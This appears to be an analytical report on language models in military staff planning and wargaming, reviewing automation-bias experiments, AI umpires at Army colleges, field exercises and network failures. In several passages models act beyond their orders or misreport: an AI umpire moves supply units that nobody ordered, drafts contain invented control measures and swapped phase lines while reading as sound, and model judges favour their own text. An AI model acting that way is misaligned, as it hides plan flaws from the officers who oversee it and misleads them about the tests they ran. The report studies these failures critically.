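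*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments. According to the abstract, reprinted by the security specialist Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, participants showed strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. But the possible harm is plain to someone making a targeting decision, and a planner whose plan lacks a fuel estimate doesn't have that reason to hesitate.

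A medical experiment comes closer to the situation critics worry about, in which officers trust software because it has been right all week. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

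The radiologists' results differ greatly from the cadets', probably in part because of the study designs. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas the cadets had to answer before seeing advice that was no more accurate than chance. Kahn and colleagues also cite Lyell and Coiera, who reported in 2016 that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies.

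A newer model than GPT-4o would probably make fewer mistakes than Donovan did, but a staff might then check it less and take longer to notice the mistakes that remained. This complicates the objection that the Donovan games used an old model.

Together, the experiments suggest that officers resist bad advice fairly well when they have already formed a view, and are more vulnerable to it when they start from a draft by a system that is usually right. The Pacific game is consistent with the second point, but none of these experiments compared a military staff working from such a draft with one working from a human draft.

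### What one team can show

Wilcox co-wrote the accounts of all three War College games, so the games are less independent than they look. He and Barry had already made the arguments about abduction and automation bias before any of the games, in *Neocentaur*, which the Modern War Institute published in early May 2025. They were also developing an alternative, a "deterministic" AI meant to give the same output for the same input. A prediction can strengthen a finding only if the researchers also decide in advance what would count against the prediction, and Wilcox and Metcalf describe no such criteria.

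A single team is also very weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that teams without AI overlook a resource limit in three games out of ten and that using Donovan raises this to six. A team with Donovan is then only twice as likely to overlook a limit if the tool does harm as it is if the tool makes no difference. A college would need about 40 teams with Donovan and 40 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even this large an effect by the usual standard of statistical significance.

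*Agentic Warfare*, by Donovan's vendor Scale AI, also says that current pilots produce "too little comparative evidence" and asks that every major wargame with AI compare staffs with and without the tools. Scale AI stands to gain from more trials and wider adoption, but these games do lack that comparison. The War College planned another game for spring 2026, for the newly established Western Hemisphere Command, partly to set standards for evaluating AI systems. The results do not seem to be public.

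A college could learn more from fewer teams by planting several flaws in each game and timing how long players take to find and repair them. It could give every team the same flawed plan, telling half that an AI wrote it and half that a colonel did. If both groups took equally long to notice the flaws, the problem would be reliance on any ready-made plan, and warnings about AI would not fix it.

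## AI as umpire in staff wargames

At the US Army Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, officers have also used a language model as an umpire. An umpire that rules too generously, or differently each time, can fail to expose a brittle plan. Human umpires are slow. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a team of experts usually debates each engagement, consults the best available data and sometimes rolls dice. A staff in a hurry may therefore stop after a turn or two of the game.

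### How a model rules on a turn

On 12 November 2025, 32 officers who had spent three days developing courses of action split into two groups and played the staff of a joint task force fighting a well-armed enemy in the Indo-Pacific. The fullest account is Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, by instructors Williams and Joyce and four students from the team that built the tool.

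For each turn, the staff entered its moves in a spreadsheet, with one row per unit. Each row listed the phase, grid square, unit, task and purpose, always in that order. An operator gave the rows to the model with a short prompt. The model already had the scenario, joint doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and probability tables for missile combat. It returned 800 to 1,200 words covering losses, new positions, fuel stocks and anything the staff's intelligence had discovered. The officers spent 60 to 90 seconds questioning or correcting the result, then entered the next moves.

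In the river example, one row might have the forward battalion delay the enemy on the east bank so the scouts can cross. Suppose the enemy fires 12 missiles and the table gives each a 25 percent chance of destroying a vehicle. (The college's tables ranged from 10 to 38 percent.) The model should report three vehicles lost and start the next turn with a weaker battalion. But the table gives only the odds per missile, not the number fired. If a real enemy would fire 40, the battalion should lose ten vehicles, so the reported loss would be too low even if the table's odds were exactly right.

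The model apparently played the enemy too. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026), an official release, includes a photograph of both groups checking "the AI's output of red reaction". Red is the enemy's colour in wargames.

### Nine turns, or 900

The two groups of officers completed nine turns between them in under three hours, an average of 4.5 each, while unaided teams managed one or two each in the same time. Each group therefore played about 2 to 4.5 times as many turns as an unaided team, less than the fivefold increase Hauck reports. Nine turns at Hauck's average of 20 minutes would fill the whole three hours, so the groups may have played some turns together, in which case up to 32 officers shared each turn. The gain is still substantial, because a staff that stops after its second turn learns little about how its plan fares later.

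Williams, Joyce and colleagues make the much larger claim that hundreds of "monte carlo" iterations inside each turn made the nine turns equal to 900. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats a calculation many times with fresh random draws, such as a new roll for every missile, and counts how often each result occurs. Ordinary software does this easily, but a language model can write a plausible-looking spread of results without making any draws.

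The second explanation seems more likely. The system's five listed components are the model, a map grid, the spreadsheet, a set of prompts and a shared drive, none of which is a simulator. The spread in one sample output also looks oddly small. The output gives average losses of friendly ships as 25 percent per engagement, with a standard deviation (the typical spread between runs) of 5 percentage points. If 12 ships each had an independent 25 percent chance of sinking, the standard deviation would be 12.5 points, and reducing it to 5 would take about 75 ships. The figure might measure partial damage, or the model might have run code that the article doesn't mention, and a log of the random draws would settle the question.

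Even real Monte Carlo runs would not amount to 900 turns, because in a turn the staff sees what happened and decides what to do next. Repeating the runs would also not correct a wrong assumption. If the model has the enemy firing 12 missiles when it would actually fire 40, every run will be too optimistic.

### What the officers caught, and what the model caught

The officers found that the model underestimated how many missiles a strong enemy would fire in a salvo, so they raised the enemy's lethality. They also corrected optimistic loss estimates. When the game outgrew the model's context window of 128,000 tokens, they had to brief it again on what had happened so far.

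They also had to stop supply units from moving without orders. Unordered moves can hide omissions in a plan. Suppose the brigade at the river forgets to order its reserve to the northern bridge. If the umpire moves the reserve there anyway, the staff won't discover the omission until the real battle. Models are known to leave tasks out of plans, so an umpire that fills such gaps is particularly unhelpful.

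Williams, Joyce and colleagues do not report how many errors the officers missed. The errors they do report mostly favoured the friendly side. The officers may have missed others, because 60 to 90 seconds is little time to check 1,000 words.

In the sixth turn, the model also reported a critical fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had not yet noticed. In the War College's Pacific game, by contrast, Donovan had overlooked a shortage of resources. The difference may lie in the setup, since the model at Leavenworth tracked fuel consumption from turn to turn. A well-designed spreadsheet might have found the shortage too, but most unaided teams had stopped long before a sixth turn.

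The groups with AI reportedly identified 40 percent more risks and possible branches than the unaided teams, but they played at least twice as many turns, so they found fewer per turn. Nobody reports how many of the extra risks were real. Williams, Joyce and colleagues want the college to make AI-enabled wargaming the default in every planning exercise from the 2026–27 academic year, but one day's results are limited evidence for such a broad change.

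### A detailed prompt helps the friendly side

The college's second experiment examined the umpire more closely. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, February 2026), by the instructor Weist and two students, Kepley and Musgrove, describes a wargame of two courses of action. They used a model with a million-token context window and told it to be impartial.

For the first COA, the officers gave the model a detailed prompt that listed every friendly action by function, such as artillery or supply. The results consistently favoured the friendly side, and the officers often had to intervene. For the second COA, they ran two copies of the model side by side, one with the detailed prompt and the other with only the main effort and key tasks. They judged the results from the simpler prompt far more realistic.

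Weist, Kepley and Musgrove suspect that too much detail kept the model from reasoning independently. Another possible explanation is that all the added detail was about the friendly side. A model given 30 lines about what the brigade will do well and three about the enemy may simply give each side credit for every line about it. The college could test which explanation is right by running the same turn with a detailed list for each side. If the bias disappears, the imbalance caused it, and staffs could keep their detailed orders.

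The finding does not fit easily with the November game. Williams, Joyce and colleagues list structured input among the conditions for success and say that earlier versions without these safeguards had unacceptable Blue bias. Yet their spreadsheet was also a detailed list of friendly tasks, and their officers also had to make the enemy more dangerous. The missile tables may have limited the bias without removing it.

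The simple prompt also has a drawback. A wargame is supposed to test the plan the staff wrote, but an umpire that sees only the plan's main points cannot find mistakes in the details. For example, if the supply annex sends loaded fuel trucks over the weaker southern bridge, a summary of the main effort won't include the error.

### Four numbers from one battle

In the third turn, three friendly companies had to fix (hold in place) a defending force of more than five companies. The model reduced the friendly side to 75 percent of its strength and the enemy to 40 percent. The staff thought this result was too good to be true. By the planning ratio in the river example, five companies in a deliberate defence could face 15 attacking companies.

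When they asked the model to explain, it cited the effects of air support and artillery, all of which were available. The officers had assumed, without saying so, that this support would be weak. They reran the turn with weaker support and got these figures for remaining friendly strength:

| | Effective air support | Weak air support |
|---|---|---|
| **Effective artillery** | 75% | 70% |
| **Weak artillery** | 65% | 55% |

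The battalion lost 10 points from weak artillery when air support was effective and 15 when air support was weak. It lost 5 points from weak air support when artillery was effective and 10 when artillery was weak. If the two effects added up, weakness in both would take away 15 points and leave 60 percent, but the model gave 55. This is an interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on the other. It makes military sense because aircraft and artillery can compensate for each other, but not when both are weak.

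Weist, Kepley and Musgrove conclude that the model's original logic was sound. The reruns support only the weaker claim that its answers changed in a sensible direction with fire support. Any model trained on enough military history will have learned that more support means fewer losses. Results of 60, 50, 35 and 10 percent would follow the same order but describe a very different battle. Determining which set is more accurate would require comparing the rulings with a validated simulation, a historical battle or a separate panel of experts.

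The interaction is also uncertain. All four figures are multiples of five, and if the model rounded to the nearest five, the unrounded figures could give anything from 15 points of extra loss to a 5-point saving when both kinds of support are weak. Repeating each case 20 times would have shown how much of the pattern was due to chance. The officers also don't say whether the figures came from the simple prompt or the detailed one, which they had just found to be biased.

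League and Dawson (2026) write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that wargames normally have few runs and uncontrolled variables.

The exchange still helped the staff because it revealed an assumption nobody had written down. The officers could now ask whether the aircraft would really come, which they needed to know regardless of the true loss figure.

### The same umpire on another day

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how often AI umpires' rulings change. Epstein had models rule again on 378 scripted player actions from nine games, using the same dice rolls so that only the umpire could change the result. In one case, a player claimed a 60 percent chance of success and the 20-sided die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the player's arguments added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, free to set its own target, chose 12 and added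 nothing to the roll, so the same action failed.

Outcomes varied more between runs when the models had more freedom. Rerunning Claude Opus 5 changed 2.9 percent of outcomes when it could only adjust the rulebook's target and 15.9 percent when it set the target itself. For Gemini, the figures were 6.1 and 13.5 percent. Replacing one model with the other changed only about three percentage points more outcomes than rerunning the same model, and nine games are too few to be sure of this difference.

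This supports giving an AI umpire firm tables, as the college did in November. It is consistent with the February experiment, because a staff can fix the rules for losses and still describe its own moves briefly.

Overall totals can hide changes in individual rulings. When Epstein had a panel of four models decide by their median, the panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. It turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so total successes rose only from 271 to 279. A college that checked only how often the friendly side won might notice almost no difference, even if the one ruling its plan depended on had been reversed.

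The models also expressed little doubt. Panel members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings, and their lowest stated confidence was 0.56. In the November game, the model attached confidence labels such as "High (75–100%)" because its prompts required them. Epstein's result is a reason to give such labels little weight until someone has checked them against outcomes.

There are good reasons for caution about the study, which is a preprint without peer review. Epstein also runs a consultancy that sells wargames. The exercise was about investigating a break-in by AI agents, so military umpires may behave differently. It also had no correct answers, so the stricter method's rulings were more consistent but not necessarily better. For example, a rulebook that always underestimated enemy missiles would produce consistent but wrong rulings.

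### Keeping combat out of the model's hands

The US Army War College leaves the most important rulings to people in its Pacific Strategy exercise, a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The exercise revives the free Kriegsspiel of nineteenth-century Prussia. The original Kriegsspiel used tables and dice, but officers who found the rules too burdensome created the free version, in which experienced umpires decided instead. According to War Room, the college's online journal, the faculty decides the outcome of large battles and a language model fills in the consequences. After one assault on Taiwan, the model's output had two amphibious brigades losing about 70 percent of their strength in a failed southern landing.

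The model had more influence outside large battles. It compared the two sides' plans and recommended outcomes. The faculty deliberately gave it no criteria, and it used three of its own: the balance of risk and decisiveness, the integration of land, sea, air and other forces, and the use of allies. These largely match the college's curriculum, as expected, since the faculty had loaded the course material into the model. The criteria may be good, but an umpire using them could favor a plan because it reads like a good student paper.

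The faculty switched to commercial systems because the government system they started with kept freezing and losing information. They edited out hallucinations and changed some outcomes to teach particular lessons, such as what it takes to recover a disabled ship. Changing outcomes is reasonable in a classroom, where the purpose is practice, but it makes the results useless as evidence of whether the plan would work.

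The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) uses a simulation to decide combat results instead. In its GenWar Sim, a user describes a move in plain English, a language model translates it into inputs, and AFSIM, an established military simulation, calculates the result. Setting up AFSIM by hand often takes a team of specialists a month or more. AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies* reports that GenWar returns a result in about a minute, though in much less detail than a long study.

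The simulation rejects impossible inputs. In Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025), an APL manager says the model can't land 16 aircraft on the moon. The simulation should prevent the wildest errors, and it makes genuine Monte Carlo runs possible, which the November game did not. It will not catch a move that is possible but wrong. If the model translates "withdraw over the northern bridge" as the southern one, and the simulation allows infantry on both bridges, the simulation will calculate the results of the wrong withdrawal.

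The model may also have to invent details. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, explains that simulations generally need exact positions, speeds and salvo sizes, which senior commanders don't specify. The US Naval War College faced this problem in Global 21, a game with over 700 participants that used simulation to help decide whether forces found and tracked ships. Officers were assigned to supply the missing details, and analysts kept track of who had decided what. If GenWar's language model supplies them instead, it could rescue a vague plan, much as the Leavenworth model did when it moved supply units on its own.

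In SAGE, another APL tool, language models can play every role, including the umpire. James Miller, an assistant director at APL, admitted that the all-AI mode "loves to go off the rails", but he thinks the stranger outcomes can give people ideas. The public accounts of GenWar describe its speed and aims, but none compares its rulings with those of human umpires.

### When the umpire shares the plan's blind spot

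Once models both draft plans and judge them, a headquarters could easily end up using the same model for both jobs. If that model drafts a plan that doesn't allow for the loss of a bridge, it may well also fail to attack the bridge when it plays the enemy. The plan would then pass a full wargame without being tested against that loss.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 draft plans have no contingency for losing the bridge, and that a plan fails the wargame only if it has this flaw and the umpire destroys the bridge. If an independent umpire destroys the bridge in half the games, 15 of the flawed plans would fail and 15 would remain among the 85 that pass, or 18 percent. An umpire with the drafter's blind spot might destroy the bridge in only one in ten games with a flawed plan. Three flawed plans would then fail and 27 would remain among the 97 that pass, or 28 percent. This is barely below the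 original 30 percent, but the staff now believes it has tested the plan.

Nobody has measured this effect in a military staff, but some indirect evidence suggests it could happen. Epstein cites research by Panickssery and colleagues, who found in 2024 that language models acting as judges favour their own text, and favour it more the better they recognise it.

A model playing the enemy may also be too restrained. League and Dawson ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers, with AI players on both sides. The players avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use. They ran each version only a few times and cannot say exactly what caused the change. Still, a staff that asks a model for "the enemy's reaction" without giving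 the enemy a clear goal may be testing its plan against an opponent that makes little effort to win.

Using another developer's model as umpire might help, but perhaps less than hoped. In Epstein's test, two models from different developers disagreed with each other only slightly more than each disagreed with itself. Both may have been right, or they may have shared the same mistakes. Disagreement within the panel did not predict which rulings would differ from the rulebook's. This casts doubt on Hill and Blair's proposal to use disagreement between AI systems as a warning, although their systems would check whole plans, while Epstein's judged single actions.

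A more reliable safeguard is to take the choice of shocks away from the model. Before anyone drafts a plan, an officer who will not work on it writes down a dozen things that could go wrong, such as a destroyed bridge, a false report or aircraft that never arrive. The umpire must then apply several of them, chosen by dice. This uses a few turns, which take less effort to run with an AI umpire, and it works against blind spots that the officer does not share.

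## Field exercises with AI in a working headquarters

In April 2026, the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used language models during a field exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Unlike the players in the college games, the brigade's staff had to move and hide while planning against an opposing force known as Geronimo.

In *Artificial Staff, Human Command*, an article for the Modern War Institute, Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie (2026) describe the exercise from inside the brigade staff. Their commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, described it to reporters on 25 June, and Wright (2026) published the transcript in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*.

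Neither account mentions the other, but both almost certainly describe the same rotation (the Army's term for a brigade's turn at the centre). The brigade and the place match. Soldier Systems Daily's *101st ABN DIV (AA) Test TEWS-I Integration on Infantry Squad Vehicle* (2026) dates the rotation to 7–17 April, which fits Bell's ten days in the exercise area, and the planners' article appeared a week after it ended, on 24 April. All four men were describing their own unit's work, and no outside evaluator has published scores for it.

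### One order, from the division to the battalions

When the division's order arrived, the staff gave it to an AI tool, which listed specified and implied tasks, limits on what the brigade could do, command relationships and deadlines. Officers then checked the list. Lajeunesse and colleagues found this faster and less error-prone than searching by hand, but they don't say how many tasks either method missed.

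The planners said the brigade sent its battalions a complete warning order within an hour, while Bell said it could do so in under half an hour. Both can be true, since Bell may have been describing the fastest case.

For mission analysis, a second tool turned the documents into a structured draft, so the operations officer could correct it instead of working from a folder of marked-up notes. Anchoring is a risk because the officer starts from the tool's version.

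Officers devised the plan themselves. In the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, and the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed the conversation, and thirty minutes later an AI tool had turned it into a first draft of the brigade order in the Army's format. The planners think this use most deserves the Army's attention, because officers work out tactics by talking and correcting themselves, and the commander's intent can get lost when someone converts their notes into formal paragraphs.

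AI tools also drafted timelines, further warning orders and the tables for synchronizing the units. Keeping these documents consistent takes a lot of work. If the brigade at the river moved its withdrawal forward by an hour, the staff would have to change the times for the bridge guards, the artillery and the reserve in each one.

Before a synchronization meeting, the brigade's executive officer had an AI tool write awkward questions about the plan. One was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. A similar question at the river would be what happens if the scouts reach the bridge after the forward battalion has withdrawn. Such questions may expose a missing branch in the plan, and using a fallible model to write them is fairly safe because a poor one wastes only a minute. The planners don't say how many questions changed a plan.

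The staff produced three complete brigade orders this way, each in roughly 23 hours.

Bell said each staff section had also "trained" its own bot on doctrine and the brigade's formats. DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put 'steel' between soldiers and the breach* (2026) describes the staff feeding doctrine into language models, so the bots may have searched those documents rather than been trained on them. In ten days, the intelligence section's bot processed more than 25,000 spot reports, which are short messages about things the drones had seen. That is about 100 an hour, and reading them at one minute each would take about 42 hours of work a day. Bell credited AI with helping the brigade respond faster than Geronimo, but he didn't say how many reports the bot misread or dropped.

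### Why the officers developed the courses of action

Bell kept AI out of COA development because language models handle three-dimensional space badly, a weakness that also appears in tests of models alone. Better map software might fix this, but Lajeunesse and colleagues would still object. In their view, the commander and an experienced staff should decide where to concentrate forces, what the reserve will do and how much risk to accept, and a headquarters makes those choices during COA development.

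The rotation therefore provides little evidence about how good AI-generated COAs would have been. The plans officer didn't ask for any, so the brigade had none to compare with its own. The decision not to ask for them doesn't contradict the best tool's high score in DASH-3, where the problems were smaller.

Developing the plan themselves also gave the officers at Fort Polk some protection against what happened in the War College's Pacific game, where the team was slow to repair Donovan's plan. The Fort Polk officers had chosen the positions and argued over the branches before the software wrote anything down, so they probably knew which parts of the plan depended on which assumptions. They were still exposed to mistakes in the earlier list of tasks, because even a plan built by hand can leave the scouts stranded if nobody on the staff knows about them.

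### Mistakes in the drafts

Lajeunesse and colleagues saw wrong unit names, inverted phase lines, and time and distance calculations that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The AI also invented control measures, the lines, points and areas on a map that coordinate units. The drafts were well written and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The planners say the section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat AI output as validated.

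Battalions would probably catch some of these mistakes even if the brigade published them. A battalion ordered to stop at a line that isn't on its map will call and ask. Inverting two phase lines is more dangerous because both names are real, so the battalion may not notice the error.

Suppose the brigade at the river uses two phase lines. Oak runs along the last ridge, four kilometres east of the river, and Elm runs along the east bank. Once the forward battalion reports that it has withdrawn past Oak, the artillery may fire at anything east of that line without asking first. The map labels both lines correctly, but the AI-drafted text swaps them.

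If the brigade published this order, the battalion commander, using the map, would report passing Oak as his last vehicle left the ridge. The gunners, using the text, would conclude that the whole battalion was across the river. They would then be free to fire at any vehicles they saw east of the bank. Those could include the battalion's own, which would still be crossing those four kilometres or queuing for the only bridge that can carry tanks. The mistake might go unnoticed until shells landed on the column.

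A fire support officer could prevent this by comparing the text with the map. A rehearsal might catch it too, if the gunners and the battalion commander pointed to Oak on the same map. Simple software could check unit names and control measures against an approved list. At Fort Polk, the final check was experienced people, and a smaller headquarters might not keep the officer who would have noticed the problem with Oak. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* argues that AI could allow smaller headquarters, but warns that removing too much expertise and redundancy could make them less resilient in combat.

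The planners don't report how many errors each draft contained, how long the checks took or whether any mistakes got through. Their list doesn't include any omitted tasks, although omissions were the main reason models missed points in MA-Bench. The brigade's tools may have left out very little, or the officers may not have noticed what was missing.

### From paperwork to rehearsals

Bell said a brigade defending at Fort Polk normally publishes its order about when Geronimo sends out its reconnaissance, so its battalions have to rush to plan and prepare their positions. His brigade's order was ready 72 hours ahead. Breaking Defense reported that the battalions had finished their plans by then, but in Wright's transcript the 72-hour figure follows a remark about the brigade's order, and Bell then describes how the battalions used the time to plan.

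If this was one of the 23-hour orders, the brigade used 23 of about 95 hours. That is roughly a quarter, which is within the one third that Army practice allows a headquarters.

The tools don't account for all 72 hours of the lead. If the same staff had needed 36 hours without AI, it would still have finished 59 hours ahead, so the tools would have added 13 hours. The rest would have come from receiving the division's order early and from the discipline to stop planning. Neither account gives this staff's time without AI. Lajeunesse and colleagues say only that they were significantly faster than most brigade staffs in such a rotation.

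The staff put part of the saved time into wargaming, which took a little over four hours on average. By the Army's planning times, four hours is enough for six or seven turns on one course of action. At the river, those turns would cover roughly the two days the brigade has to hold. Bell said his staff used the time to test several branches and sequels (plans for what follows the current operation).

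The battalions benefited too. They put in every obstacle they had planned, rehearsed the defence and then added more obstacles. The defence held even though Geronimo launched three chemical attacks and tried to breach it with robots.

The staff and the battalions provided the adaptability here. AI shortened the paperwork, and people used the time saved to think through what might go wrong and practise their responses. A company that has rehearsed moving to its second position can do so in gas masks without waiting for a new order. Neither account describes a model detecting or repairing a failed plan.

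The brigade's other advantages included more than 500 drones and electronic warfare equipment, which Bell called "absolutely vital" for working out where Geronimo would try to break through. Nobody can say how much the extra planning time contributed without comparing the brigade to a similar one that had the drones but no AI. One rotation also cannot show whether a headquarters improves with practice; a repeated series such as XVIII Airborne Corps's Scarlet Dragon is better suited to that.

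Bell relied on both AI and mission command during the rotation, which suggests that a headquarters doesn't have to choose between them. He accepted that a company might be out of contact for up to eight hours, and one battalion moved more than 17 kilometres around Geronimo without being detected. Units out of contact have to act on the commander's intent, and AI on the brigade staff evidently didn't prevent them from doing so.

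### A network that stayed up

According to the planners' Modern War Institute article, the AI tools ran in a "benign, connected, unclassified training environment". The planners warn that commercial models hosted on distant servers need connections the Army may not have in combat. The rotation therefore did not test the most important condition, which is operating without reliable connections.

The conditions Bell describes at Fort Polk sound harsher. He expected the enemy to contest his communications, so his command posts used cables instead of Wi-Fi, removed Bluetooth signals and relied mainly on Starshield, a satellite service, for long-distance links. The posts moved every 18 to 30 hours, and Geronimo never found them.

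Both descriptions may be accurate. Radio links between units could have suffered while the planners' computers stayed online. The main command post, which did most of the planning, also spent its first four days at an airfield before moving into the exercise area. Neither account says which connection the AI tools used.

The officers developed the plan themselves, so a lost connection might only have delayed them, depending on when it happened. If the network had failed just after the plans officer finished speaking, the staff would have had to write the order by hand, but they would still have had the map, the whiteboard and their memory of the discussion. A failure during mission analysis could be worse, because the staff might have a partly checked list of tasks and little time to start again.

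Bell had prepared his infantry for this sort of loss by having units go through each live-fire exercise first without digital systems, then with them. He doesn't describe the brigade staff doing the same with AI. Lajeunesse and colleagues recommend that staffs assume the connection will fail and rehearse planning without the tools.

### When the links did fail

At Ivy Mass, a May 2026 exercise in Colorado, the Army attacked the 4th Infantry Division's links while the division was testing a new command network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). The attackers had a dozen high-powered jammers and 11 cyber teams, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* (2026).

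Partial jamming helped the opposing force more than cutting the links completely, according to its commander, Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher. When the network became slow or unreliable, soldiers assumed something was broken and spent their time troubleshooting instead of using their jamming detectors. A complete shutdown, he said, drives a brigade to find workarounds.

Engineers also attached devices to the division's vehicles to simulate the loss of satellite and mobile links. Feeney (2026), in *Emulating the invisible threat*, quotes one engineer saying that reports about overcoming interference rose from the usual two or three per exercise to hundreds. The increase suggests that soldiers faced far more interference and learned to report it, but it doesn't show whether they made good decisions.

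Neither account gives results for AI planning tools. Partial jamming could harm a cloud-based tool more than an outage would, for example if the division's main order reached the server but its annexes didn't. The staff might not notice a problem, and if they did, they would blame a slow connection. Developers are working on algorithms for NGC2 that should help users tell jamming from ordinary faults.

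Brigades have similar trouble at the National Training Center in California. Breaking Defense's *California jammin'* (2026) reports that the opposing force there can't completely silence a visiting brigade, because units can switch to backup systems. But the backups may offer only crackling radio or text messages instead of a digital map. Decisions slow down, and brigades send their units into the fight a few at a time. Captain Jake Thomas, who heads the opposing force's information warfare section, sees "an over-reliance on technology".

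The opposing force also uses generative AI to produce fake orders and imitate the voices of visiting commanders. Its commander says these methods have worked in tests. The article doesn't report whether a visiting staff ever entered a fake order into an AI tool, but a tool that quickly extracts tasks from a real order would probably do the same with a convincing forgery. Someone therefore has to confirm where an order came from before the software processes it.

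Heat can disable a system without enemy action. Kommersant's *Тяжело в учении, нелегко в бою* (2026), relaying American press reports, describes overheated servers and failing batteries at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. Digital maps were sometimes unavailable, yet NGC2, which includes AI for planning and logistics, reportedly performed very well. GeekWeek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*, also drawing on American reports, quotes the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, as calling the system functional but not optimised. Neither article gives scores for plans made before and after a failure.

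### NATO, Britain and elsewhere

European headquarters have used AI in larger exercises, but their public accounts contain few results. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 concludes* (2026) describes a nine-day exercise with about 8,000 participants. All headquarters under NATO's operational command now use the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform, to follow events and reach decisions faster. The centre doesn't report how much time the system saved, what mistakes it made or whether anyone cut its connections.

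During Exercise Arrcade Strike, up to 500 staff of the British-led Allied Rapid Reaction Corps worked in disused tunnels at Charing Cross station in London. The British Army's *Deep Underground* says they handled more than ten terabytes of data a day with help from an AI-powered system called Asgard. *Soldier* magazine's *Underground op at Charing Cross* (2026) adds that Asgard can turn days of staff work into hours and that troops can reach it even in highly contested digital environments. The second claim, if true, would matter a great deal for brittleness, but the magazine gives no test results to support it.

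Asgard had already appeared in Hedgehog, a 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia. A British officer told Janes that the system had cut the digital steps of targeting from hours or days to seconds or minutes. This claim is again about speed, and it covers only the choice of targets and weapons, which is one part of a staff's work.

In September 2025, the US Army's Southern European Task Force, Africa, used the AI system Maven in a wargame at Vicenza, Italy, and its planners considered how they would work if the system suddenly went offline. Military Times reported that they considered this question but did not report a result.

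Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Drones, electronic warfare, reconnaissance* that Ukrainian officers have helped NATO staffs test their planning assumptions against recent battlefield experience. The text doesn't mention AI planning tools. Lajeunesse and colleagues say that China and Russia have both prioritized AI-enabled command for several years. This report doesn't establish whether Chinese or Ukrainian headquarters have tested such tools with jammed links or false data.

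In October 2026 the US Army's III Armored Corps tried AI tools in a planning exercise with British and Polish partners. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026) uses this and other recent exercises to warn that false information can pass from one tool to another. In its hypothetical example, one AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike, a second puts the summary in a briefing and a third retrieves the briefing as background. An officer then has three documents that seem to confirm one another, although all three come from the same invented event.

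An enemy could exploit the same weakness with a single false report that the northern bridge had fallen. If three documents repeated it, the brigade might take them as separate confirmations and abandon its best withdrawal route. Eurasia Review recommends planting such faults in exercises and keeping records that link each claim to its origin, so that an officer can see that the three documents rest on one report.

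## Whether headquarters and their tools improve between exercises

When an exercise exposes a fault in an AI tool, only a later exercise can show whether it was fixed. XVIII Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment Army headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, has run a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon since 2020. It used them to develop the Maven Smart System, the platform that NATO headquarters now use. Most of the work has been on targeting, in which a staff finds a target, gets approval to strike it and passes it to a unit that can hit it. Targeting is a narrower task than staff planning, and mistakes in it are easier to see.

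### What changed between rounds of Scarlet Dragon

The U.S. Department of War traces the series to a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps headquarters. According to MeriTalk (2024), Major General John Cogbill told a conference in August 2024 that it was at first "just a fires exercise". Software searched data covering a wide area for possible targets, and soldiers passed them on digitally.

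In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) describes how the corps and its suppliers improved the system. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. Companies worked in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises, so soldiers soon found out whether a new version worked. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the corps's AI fires officer, set goals for each cycle instead of fixed requirements. A contractor, ECS Federal, brought in and dropped software companies, and the programme sometimes gave two companies the same task to see which did better. Engineers from Palantir, which supplied the user interface, worked beside the soldiers in exercises and on several deployments abroad.

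In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate when the weather changed. They told the developers, who improved it for different conditions. At other times, operators switched off an algorithm when they saw its accuracy fall. The DASH tool that chose an infrared weapon for a cloudy day had a similar weakness, but its developers had only two weeks, whereas the soldiers and developers at Fort Bragg would meet again in the next cycle.

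This is good evidence of adaptability if the people who can repair the software count as part of the system. It does not show antifragility, because Probasco gives no accuracy figures from before the weather changed, just after it changed, and after the repair.

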